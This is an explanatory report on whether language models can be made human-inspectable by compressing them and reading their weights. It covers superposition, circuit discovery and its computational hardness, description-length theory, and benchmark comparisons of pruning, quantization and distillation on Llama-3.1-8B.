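# Can large neural networks be made human-inspectable by compressing them and reading their parameters?

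## What it means to inspect a network by reading its parameters

A neural network is a program made of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. A large language model has billions of parameters, sometimes a trillion or more, and anyone who has the file can print them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the subject as odd because researchers know the weights exactly, can compute any output and can intervene anywhere inside the network, but still do not understand it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks through their internal computations. One proposal for doing this is to make the network small or simple enough for people to read.

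### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is 2.3.

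Each token enters as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and this vector begins what researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

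The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each row of $W_1$ holds the $d$ weights of one neuron. The neuron multiplies the $d$ numbers of the stream by these weights, sums the products and adds a bias. It then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to get its activation.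 The matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds back to the stream.

A network's weights are the same for every input, while its activations change with every token. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Reading the weights is then like reading machine code without the source code.

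### Why a weight's value says nothing by itself

A reader can't interpret a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, as Olah argues, the meaning of a weight of 0.5 between two neurons depends on what the activations at both ends mean. A reader could label the neurons and then understand the weights if every neuron stood for one recognizable thing, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

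The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration, and their smallest case fits on a page. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, must pass through a single hidden number $h$ (a neuron, in loose usage) and come out again on the other side. One solution uses the weights 1 and −1:

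$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x'_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad x'_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h).$$

Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8. Then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, at strength 0.6, then $h = -0.6$ and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is also correct. If both are present at these strengths, then $h = 0.2$ and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, when they should be 0.8 and 0.6.

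Training settles on this arrangement when features are rare. Suppose each feature appears with probability $p$, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network has no biases (constant offsets). A network that uses the neuron only for $x_1$ loses $x_2$ whenever it appears, for an average squared error of $p/3$. The sharing network errs only when both features appear together, for an average squared error of $p^2/3$. If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error twentyfold. Most topics are absent from most text, so the incentive to share is strong.

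Someone reading the trained weights might see that a later neuron takes in $h$ with a weight of 0.5. Through that weight, the first feature raises the later neuron's activation and the second lowers it, but the reader can't separate the two effects from the weight alone, or even tell that there are two. In a real network, each neuron would have hundreds or thousands of such inputs, and any of them might be a mixture.

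A further problem is that individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply any invertible linear transformation to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically even though those weights have new values. Neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which singles out their axes. This makes it possible for a neuron to have one meaning, but doesn't guarantee it.

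Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Polysemantic neurons pose the same practical problem for someone reading weights whether or not superposition causes them.

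Most of the field has set the weights aside and studied activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects to this in *Paper Summary*, a post on its own work with parameters. Activations are the inputs and outputs of the computations, and knowing them does not yet explain how the network gets from one to the other. Explaining a network therefore requires both, since weights can't be understood without activations either.

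### Circuits and ablation

Most attempts to explain part of a network look for a circuit, the small part of the network that produces one behavior. Researchers draw the network as a graph, with computing units as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They test a candidate circuit by ablation, which means switching off nodes and running the network again.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks the right name (Mary) above the wrong one (John) 99.3% of the time. The circuit they found for this task has 26 heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last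 group copies the remaining name to the output.

The results of switching off a head depend heavily on what replaces its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences followed the same templates but used three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but not the information needed to solve the task, which was which name had occurred twice.

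Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient, by switching off everything outside it, or whether it is necessary, by switching off the circuit itself. Neither test is fully reliable, because networks have redundant parts. In GPT-2 small, certain "backup" heads begin to copy the name only once the regular name-copying heads are off. An experimenter who removes a part and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that the part was doing nothing.

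The size of a node also determines how much a circuit explains. GPT-2 small's residual stream is 768 numbers wide, which gives each attention head nearly 200,000 weights. A 26-head circuit therefore covers about five million weights without explaining each one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) instead counts a single neuron or channel as a node and a single nonzero weight as an edge. Finding a circuit amounts to reading parameters only at this level of detail.

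### Four tests of an inspectable network

"Interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and the complaint is still partly valid. In this report, a network is inspectable if people can give an account of it that is complete, faithful, short enough to read and testable.

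Completeness means that the account covers everything the network does. Circuit research uses the word more narrowly. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete when it contains all the nodes the model uses for one task. Their own circuit fell short even of this standard, since it failed the hardest of their tests and they left the MLPs intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition. It splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and requires the parts to add up to the original weights. This ensures that none of the weights are left out, but not that anyone understands the parts.

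Faithfulness is harder to pin down. In the weaker sense a circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioral faithfulness and want more, namely that the intermediate steps of the explanation match the intermediate activations of the network. Two programs can give the same answers by different methods, and an account of one is then no account of the other. A recent case shows how slippery scores are. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 attention heads running alone kept about 60% of the model's margin on its task, and a larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A circuit that outperforms the network it came from is leaving something out, presumably heads that push the other way. (GPT-2 small has such heads too; they lower the score of the correct name.)

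The best standard for "short enough to read" is still Lipton's simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. His companion notion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Both are still used, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of simpler kinds of model. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, since a linear formula with enough terms or a deep enough decision tree can be more opaque than a compact neural network. Making the file smaller doesn't necessarily make a model readable either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

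An explanation of a model is testable if it could turn out to be false. Barez and colleagues propose a simple test, which measures how much more accurately people who have seen the explanation predict the model's behavior on new inputs than people who haven't. They also suggest comparing any circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and checking that a second run with a different random seed gives the same result.

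Each of the four tests is easy to pass alone, but it is hard to pass all four on the same network. The raw list of weights is complete and perfectly faithful, but nobody can read it. A description like "This head copies names" is short and testable but covers almost none of the network.

### How long the reading would take

A person looking at one parameter per second without stopping would need about 324 days to get through a language model with 28 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A model with 8 billion parameters, which a good personal computer can run, would take about 250 years, and one with a trillion would take about 32,000 years.

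A thousand readers could get through the 8 billion parameters in three months, but each would have seen only a thousandth of the network, and someone would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

These figures include only the time spent looking at the weights. Understanding them takes far longer. In a model trained specifically to be easy to read, Gao and colleagues still spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. One of those circuits had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Assuming an eight-hour day, working out what its nine weights did and checking the answer took about three thousand times as long as the nine seconds needed to look at them.

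Olah notes that a compiled operating system is also enormous, yet people do eventually make sense of such things. Reverse engineers find functions and recognize repeated patterns, so they can understand the program without reading every byte. If a network's weights have similar structure, the arithmetic above overstates the labor. Unlike trained weights, however, a compiled operating system began as source code that people organized so that others could follow it. Experiments have to determine whether trained weights contain enough regularity for the same shortcuts to work.

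### Fewer bits, fewer parameters, fewer connections

A network that is too large to read could be shrunk. People use "shrinking" for at least three different things without distinguishing them, and a small example shows the differences. A weight matrix that connects 1,000 channels of the residual stream to 1,000 neurons has a million weights and, at 16 bits per weight, takes up 16 million bits.

Quantizing a network of a million weights to, say, 4 bits each shrinks the file to 4 million bits, but the reader still has a million weights to interpret, and every neuron is still connected to 1,000 channels. The number of bits determines the file size and limits how much information a network can store, but the number of weights and connections is what makes the network hard to read.

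Pruning half of the neurons leaves 500,000 weights. There is less to read, but each surviving neuron still has 1,000 inputs and is no easier to make out. (Pruning single weights here and there, in place of whole neurons, does thin out the connections as well.)

Reducing the number of connections per neuron is a separate aim from shrinking the file, and a larger network can achieve it. If 10,000 neurons replace the 1,000, and each takes input from only 100 channels, there are still a million nonzero weights. Tracing any one neuron now takes a tenth of the steps, and with ten times as many neurons there is less pressure on features to share them. But the file grows, because it must now record which million of the ten million possible positions hold a weight, and that takes up to 4.7 million extra bits. The network that is easiest to read may therefore be inefficient to store. Gao and colleagues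 do something similar when they widen their models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the largest open models, achieve none of the three. Such a model contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the computation per token, but every expert's weights still exist and almost all are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense. In product announcements, "sparse" usually refers to this design, which hardly helps someone reading the parameters because they would have to read all the experts to know what the model can do.

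There are three routes to an inspectable network. One is to compress an existing model by pruning, quantization or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate it) and hope that the result is small enough to follow. Another is to read the weights, either in a network whose training forced most of them to zero or after splitting an ordinary network's matrices into simple parts. The third is to read features, the recurring patterns in the activations, rather than the weights. This is mostly done with sparse autoencoders, small added networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The third route has made the most progress on large models, but it reveals the least about their parameters.

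## Theory: how small a network can get, and how hard it is to search

Compressing a network until people can read it works only if a small enough version exists and someone can find it. Theorists have results on both conditions, and together these suggest that the smallest version of a network could be one of the hardest to read.

### The shortest description of a network

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down so that someone else can reconstruct it. For models of data, the standard way to count these bits is a two-part code. A sender first transmits a model, then uses the model's predictions to encode the data, so that an outcome the model gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A better model shortens the second part but usually takes more bits to specify.

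Suppose the data are $n$ flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips determine the bias only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the sender would waste bits by transmitting it to thirty decimal places. Stating the bias to within $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, or ten bits for a million flips. In the classical theory every parameter needs this many bits, so a model with $d$ parameters needs about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits.

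The classical count assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, which is false for neural networks. Consider a network with two weights that computes $y = abx$. Only the product $ab$ matters, so the weights 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 6, and a sender who pays for both numbers is paying too much. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the two-part code to such models. They measured its redundancy, which is how much longer the message is than it would be if sender and receiver already knew the true distribution of the data. They proved that some two-part code has redundancy

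$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number that affects only the slower-growing term.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely you have to specify the weights to get the behavior. The weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best form a region whose volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so each halving of $\epsilon$ adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description needed to locate it. (The code sets $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/n$, since $n$ data points don't justify a finer grid, and this gives $\lambda \log n$.) With two independent weights, the region is a disk of radius about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, half the number of weights. In the network $y = abx$ with a target product of 6, the region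 is a strip along the curve $ab = 6$. Only its width shrinks, as $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the same as for a single independent weight.

If $\lambda$ is far below $d/2$ in a large network, the network has a much shorter description than its parameter count suggests. Nobody knows $\lambda$ for a large transformer, so it has to be estimated. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have worked out the value for simple linear cases, such as deep networks without nonlinear functions. The paper adds only an upper bound for networks with three layers.

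Urdshals and colleagues tested their estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and at checkpoints throughout training. They estimated $\lambda$ by letting the weights drift at random near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose. They also rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a larger estimated $\lambda$ needed more values, and linear fits to this relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.98 or better.

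This is encouraging, but the fit looks stronger than it is. The lines leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so part of the agreement could come from training time alone, and plotting the number of values against training steps gives a similar curve. The theory predicts a straight line in bits, the logarithm of the number of values, rather than in the number itself, although the two are hard to tell apart over a short range. And a loss increase of 0.5 is not small, because the model then typically gives the correct token 39% less probability.

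The estimates of $\lambda$ are too small to be right in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues themselves call them unrealistic. With $\lambda = 500$ and a hundred billion data points, $\lambda\log_2 n$ is about 18,000 bits, or one page of text, which is too little to specify a language model. The estimates may rank checkpoints of the same model correctly, but they can't yet be used to determine how small a model could get.

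The evidence is also weakest for the kinds of compression that would matter most to someone reading the parameters. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship mostly held but flattened for the 6.9-billion-parameter model late in training. When they removed whole attention heads, the curves were too irregular to compare with $\lambda$.

### How much a parameter can hold

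A more direct way to find a lower limit on network size is to measure how much information networks store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, cities and universities. Because they made up the facts, they knew how many bits the facts contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in a form they could use to answer questions. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

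Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can be used to encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the model must have memorized the difference. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage per weight increased the amount memorized by only 9%.

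Later estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model (here, one with 1.5 billion parameters). That figure came from the largest dataset tried, so the adapter's true capacity may be higher. All of these experiments measure how much information a particular training run stored, and a better training procedure might store more.

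An 8-billion-parameter model that stored 2 bits of facts per parameter would hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Any description that preserved all of those facts would have to be at least that long. A 100,000-word book is about 600 kilobytes of plain text, so the description would fill about 3,300 books, which would take 64 years to read at one a week. At Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fill 6,000 books.

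Ordinary prose is much less dense than these books, which would have no wasted characters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word. At that density, the model's facts would fill at least 230,000 books.

The figure of 16 billion bits is a lower limit for a model full of facts, and an actual 8-billion-parameter model may hold fewer. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, some two thousand times what it could memorize by their measure, so it had more than enough text to fill it. But much of the internet is junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk with one part of useful text, their models stored a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as they did without the junk,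 at 100 exposures per fact.

### Facts are bulky, algorithms are difficult

Several thousand books of facts might be easier to read than their size in bits suggests. A telephone directory is long, but nobody has to understand it. Once you know how the entries are organized, you can look up the ones you care about and have a computer search the rest. Algorithms can be harder to read than their size suggests, because a single page of code can take days to understand.

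*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives evidence that compression affects factual knowledge and reasoning ability differently. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and used them to test open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count but not with release date, so newer models scored about the same as older models of the same size. By contrast, an earlier analysis using standard benchmarks of reasoning and general ability found that capability per parameter doubled roughly every 3.5 months.

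Li's explanation is that training methods can find shorter ways to carry out a procedure but can't shorten an arbitrary fact. If a university's founding year could be any of 500 years, the model needs about 9 bits to store it, however clever its design. The explanation is plausible, but the claim about procedures is inferred from benchmark scores, since nobody has counted the bits a language model uses for reasoning. The facts would fill at least 3,300 books, but no comparable minimum is known for the algorithms, which might fill far fewer.

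A network's algorithms are much harder to read because the same weights also store its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that 2 bits of knowledge in an 8-bit weight is already a quarter of the theoretical maximum, and conclude that the knowledge must be packed tightly across all the layers.

### Why short is not the same as readable

If a file is as short as possible, no part of it is predictable from the rest, because you could leave that part out and make the file shorter. Such a file looks like a series of coin flips and lacks the redundancy that readers depend on. In the date "Tuesday, 8 December 2026", the weekday is redundant, so a good compressor would drop it, but it helps a person notice a mistake. Programmers use descriptive variable names and familiar idioms for similar reasons, even though they make the file longer.

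Trained networks are far from this extreme, since each 16-bit weight seems to hold about 2 to 4 bits of information. But some of the unused capacity is in each weight's last digits, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li could round the weights to 8 bits without loss. This rounding, called quantization, doesn't make the network any easier to read.

Superposition is a form of compression that does affect the reader, since it saves neurons at the cost of making their weights ambiguous. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how large such savings can be when a network has to compute with its features as well as store them. For a broad class of problems, such as detecting many pairs of features that occur together, a network that computes $m'$ output features needs at least on the order of

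$$\sqrt{m'\log m'}\ \text{neurons} \quad\text{and}\quad m'\log m'\ \text{parameters},$$

and they give constructions that come close to these limits. For a million output features, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters. A network in which every output feature had its own neuron would need a million neurons, more than 200 times as many.

So a network can reduce its neuron count far more than its parameter count. *Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes that models are probably under strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible. If trained networks do this, making one readable means adding neurons back, so the readable version will be wider than the original.

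Even if the wider network has no more nonzero weights than before, recording where they are takes more bits. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. If a fraction $p$ of the weights survive, and they can be anywhere, naming their positions costs

$$\log_2\frac1p + \frac{1-p}{p}\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits per surviving weight. For $p = 0.001$ this is $9.97 + 1.44 = 11.4$ bits. The first term is the cost of picking one position out of a thousand, and the second arises because the surviving weights are not neatly spaced with one in each thousand. A weight with a 16-bit value therefore takes 27.4 bits in total. If its value needed only 4 bits, its address would cost almost three times as much as its value. For a network with 10 million surviving weights, the addresses alone come to 114 million bits, or 14 megabytes.

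The extra bits hold part of what the network has learned, because they record which neurons it connects. Gao and colleagues note that this gives a larger model more freedom than a smaller one with the same number of nonzero weights. Information that a dense network stores in the exact values of its weights can be stored in the pattern of connections instead, which is easier for a person to follow.

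### When a shorter description does help

A shorter description is sometimes easier to understand. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. A reader learns much more about multiplication from the instructions. Deleting a neuron that never activates, or one of two neurons that do the same thing, also makes a network smaller and easier to read.

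Networks sometimes replace memorized examples with a rule, and limited capacity seems to encourage this. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models memorized less and began to generalize. One theory is that a model without room for every example has to find information that several examples share. A smaller network might then be easier to read because it contains more rules and fewer special cases.

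But the same shortage of space also encourages superposition. A network can save space both by learning a rule and by giving one neuron several jobs. We have no theorem that predicts which it will do more of, so this has to be measured for each network. Compression helps a reader by removing things they would otherwise have had to read, but it can also make the network harder to read by merging things they need to tell apart.

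The language of the description also matters. The code of Urdshals and colleagues assigns short descriptions to whatever takes up a large volume in weight space, so "simple" means simple for that network architecture. There is no reason to expect the concepts that people find simple, such as being inside a quotation, to have the shortest descriptions in this code. A person wants a description that is short in terms they already know, which is a different quantity to minimize and much harder to define.

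Such a description might not exist for everything a network does. Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several nodes that also served other functions, even in models with 99.9% of their weights set to zero. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, and allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

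Even if a network contains a small readable circuit for some behavior, someone has to find it. There are about $2 \times 10^{39}$ ways to choose 12 neurons from 10,000, which is too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any algorithm could avoid an exhaustive search. They studied standalone MLPs and treated each neuron as a unit.

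One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that, running alone, produces the same output as the full network on one particular input. They proved that this is NP-complete. You can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few theorists expect. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. Testing every input is impractical, since a network with just 300 yes-or-no inputs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible combinations of them.

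The usual ways around such results mostly fail here. The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow. It also stays hard when an approximate answer is enough, at least under the definitions Adolfi and colleagues considered, which include coming within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit and being right with high probability. They found similar hardness for other standard tasks, such as finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

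Some more modest questions are easy. An algorithm can quickly find all the neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behavior and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable. To do this, the algorithm starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit from just before the change still works, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. The rest may include any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

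Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much of what happens in practice. A popular automatic method for finding circuits removes components one by one whenever the effect on behavior is small, which works well for finding quasi-minimal circuits but poorly for finding minimal ones. This would explain why some circuits have superfluous parts, and why some match the network only on the inputs used to find them. Even in the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, the pruning algorithm left some nodes that hardly mattered, and the researchers removed them by hand.

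Still, a worst-case result only shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks. The networks in a hardness proof are built to encode difficult puzzles, rather than trained to predict text. Satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true, is NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many large practical cases. Because the single-input circuit problem is also NP-complete, researchers can translate it into satisfiability and try those programs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

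Some recent evidence is more hopeful. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Finding the best such pair is NP-hard, so they alternate between improving one matrix and improving the other, with no guarantee of reaching the best answer. This was good enough to extract compact circuits from models with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B), though in that largest model they replaced only one matrix.

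A reader may not need the smallest circuit, since one with 15 nodes is almost as easy to read as one with 12. But without a way to find the minimum, nobody can tell whether a circuit has 5,000 nodes because the mechanism is complicated or because the search was poor. There is a more fundamental obstacle to guaranteeing that nothing is hidden, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can have properties that no efficient inspection will find.

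## Benchmarks: how far existing models can be shrunk

Engineers compress language models to save memory and electricity, and rarely to read their parameters. Their benchmarks are still the best evidence of how small an existing model can get while performing its tasks.

### Removing weights

The simplest kind of pruning, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. This ignores the inputs, and a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always tiny. Wanda, a widely used method from 2023, therefore scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input:

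$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the norm of input $j$ (the square root of its summed squares) over a small sample of text, which engineers call calibration data. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron. Suppose two neurons take the same four inputs, with typical sizes 0.2, 6, 1 and 2. Their weights and scores might be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2&-0.5&0.3\\-0.4&0.1&0.8&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&1.2&0.5&0.6\\0.08&0.6&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

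When removing half of the first neuron's four weights, magnitude pruning keeps 0.9 and −0.5, while Wanda keeps the other two. If the inputs are exactly 0.2, 6, 1 and 2, the neuron's sum is 1.48 before pruning, 1.80 after Wanda and −0.32 after magnitude pruning.

SparseGPT, also from 2023, adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. In the example, lowering the 0.2 weight to about 0.147 would bring Wanda's sum of 1.80 back to 1.48. No single adjustment can restore the original sum for every input, so SparseGPT searches for the one that minimizes squared error over the calibration data.

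Both methods can delete weights anywhere in a matrix, or exactly two of every four neighboring weights. The two-in-four pattern runs faster on suitable chips but usually reduces accuracy more, because it restricts which weights can be deleted.

### Rounding weights

Quantization to 4 bits replaces each weight with one of 16 evenly spaced values. In the usual format, which *BitShare* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes, 128 neighboring weights share a step size $s$ and an offset $z$. The computer stores each weight as a whole number $q$ from 0 to 15 and converts it back to $\hat w = s(q - z)$. If the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.9, the step is 0.1 and the offset is 6. A weight of 0.234 is stored as 8 and comes back as 0.2. Including the step size and offset, the format takes 4.16 bits per weight.

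GPTQ, a common quantization method, rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. AWQ, another, takes special care of weights with large inputs, for the same reason as Wanda. Ren and colleagues cite a striking result from AWQ's developers, who rounded a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits. Keeping just 1% of the input channels at full precision cut its perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.)

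### Training a smaller copy

Distillation trains a small student model to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next token, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between their distributions. The student learns more from each token than it would from text alone, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible.

The student needs starting weights, and deriving them from the teacher takes the least compute. In a prune-then-distill pipeline, engineers remove parts of the teacher and then train the smaller model to imitate the original. Nvidia's Minitron models began as Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Nvidia removed half the layers for one version, and kept all the layers but made them narrower for another. A newer method, Low-Rank Clone, compresses the teacher's matrices into smaller ones instead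 of deleting parts outright, and optimizes that compression while training the student.

### What half a model can still do

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), the most useful comparison of these methods, tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba. The table gives the Llama results. The figures for knowledge, reasoning and instruction following are percentages of the original model's score. The GSM8K figure is the percentage of grade-school math word problems answered correctly.

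| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | GSM8K | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.8 | 15.0 GB |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 GB |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 | 36.9 | 15.0 GB |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100 | 73.3 | 5.4 GB |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 5.4 GB |
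| Minitron, fewer layers | 92.3 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 30.0 | 8.5 GB |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 8.5 GB |

Quantization does best by a wide margin, though it still loses 13–19% of the reasoning score. Pruning doesn't shrink the file, because the file still stores the zeros. The Minitron models shrink by a factor of only about 1.8, and they took far more computing to produce. Von Rad and colleagues estimate 120 to 140 hours of training on hardware with 20,480 GB of memory, equivalent to 256 large GPUs, whereas Wanda needed 41 seconds and 16 GB.

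Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression has a "knowledge bias", meaning that it preserves facts better than reasoning. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the knowledge tests are multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On MMLU, which has four options per question, pruning Llama with Wanda lowered its score from 61.4% to 40.6%. The pruned model kept 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original margin over guessing. The reasoning average has the same flaw, since one of its three tests is also multiple-choice. The pruned model scored 23.3% on that test, slightly worse than guessing, yet this counts as keeping 70% of the original's ability. On the two tests where the model has to produce its own answer, it kept only a quarter of its original score.

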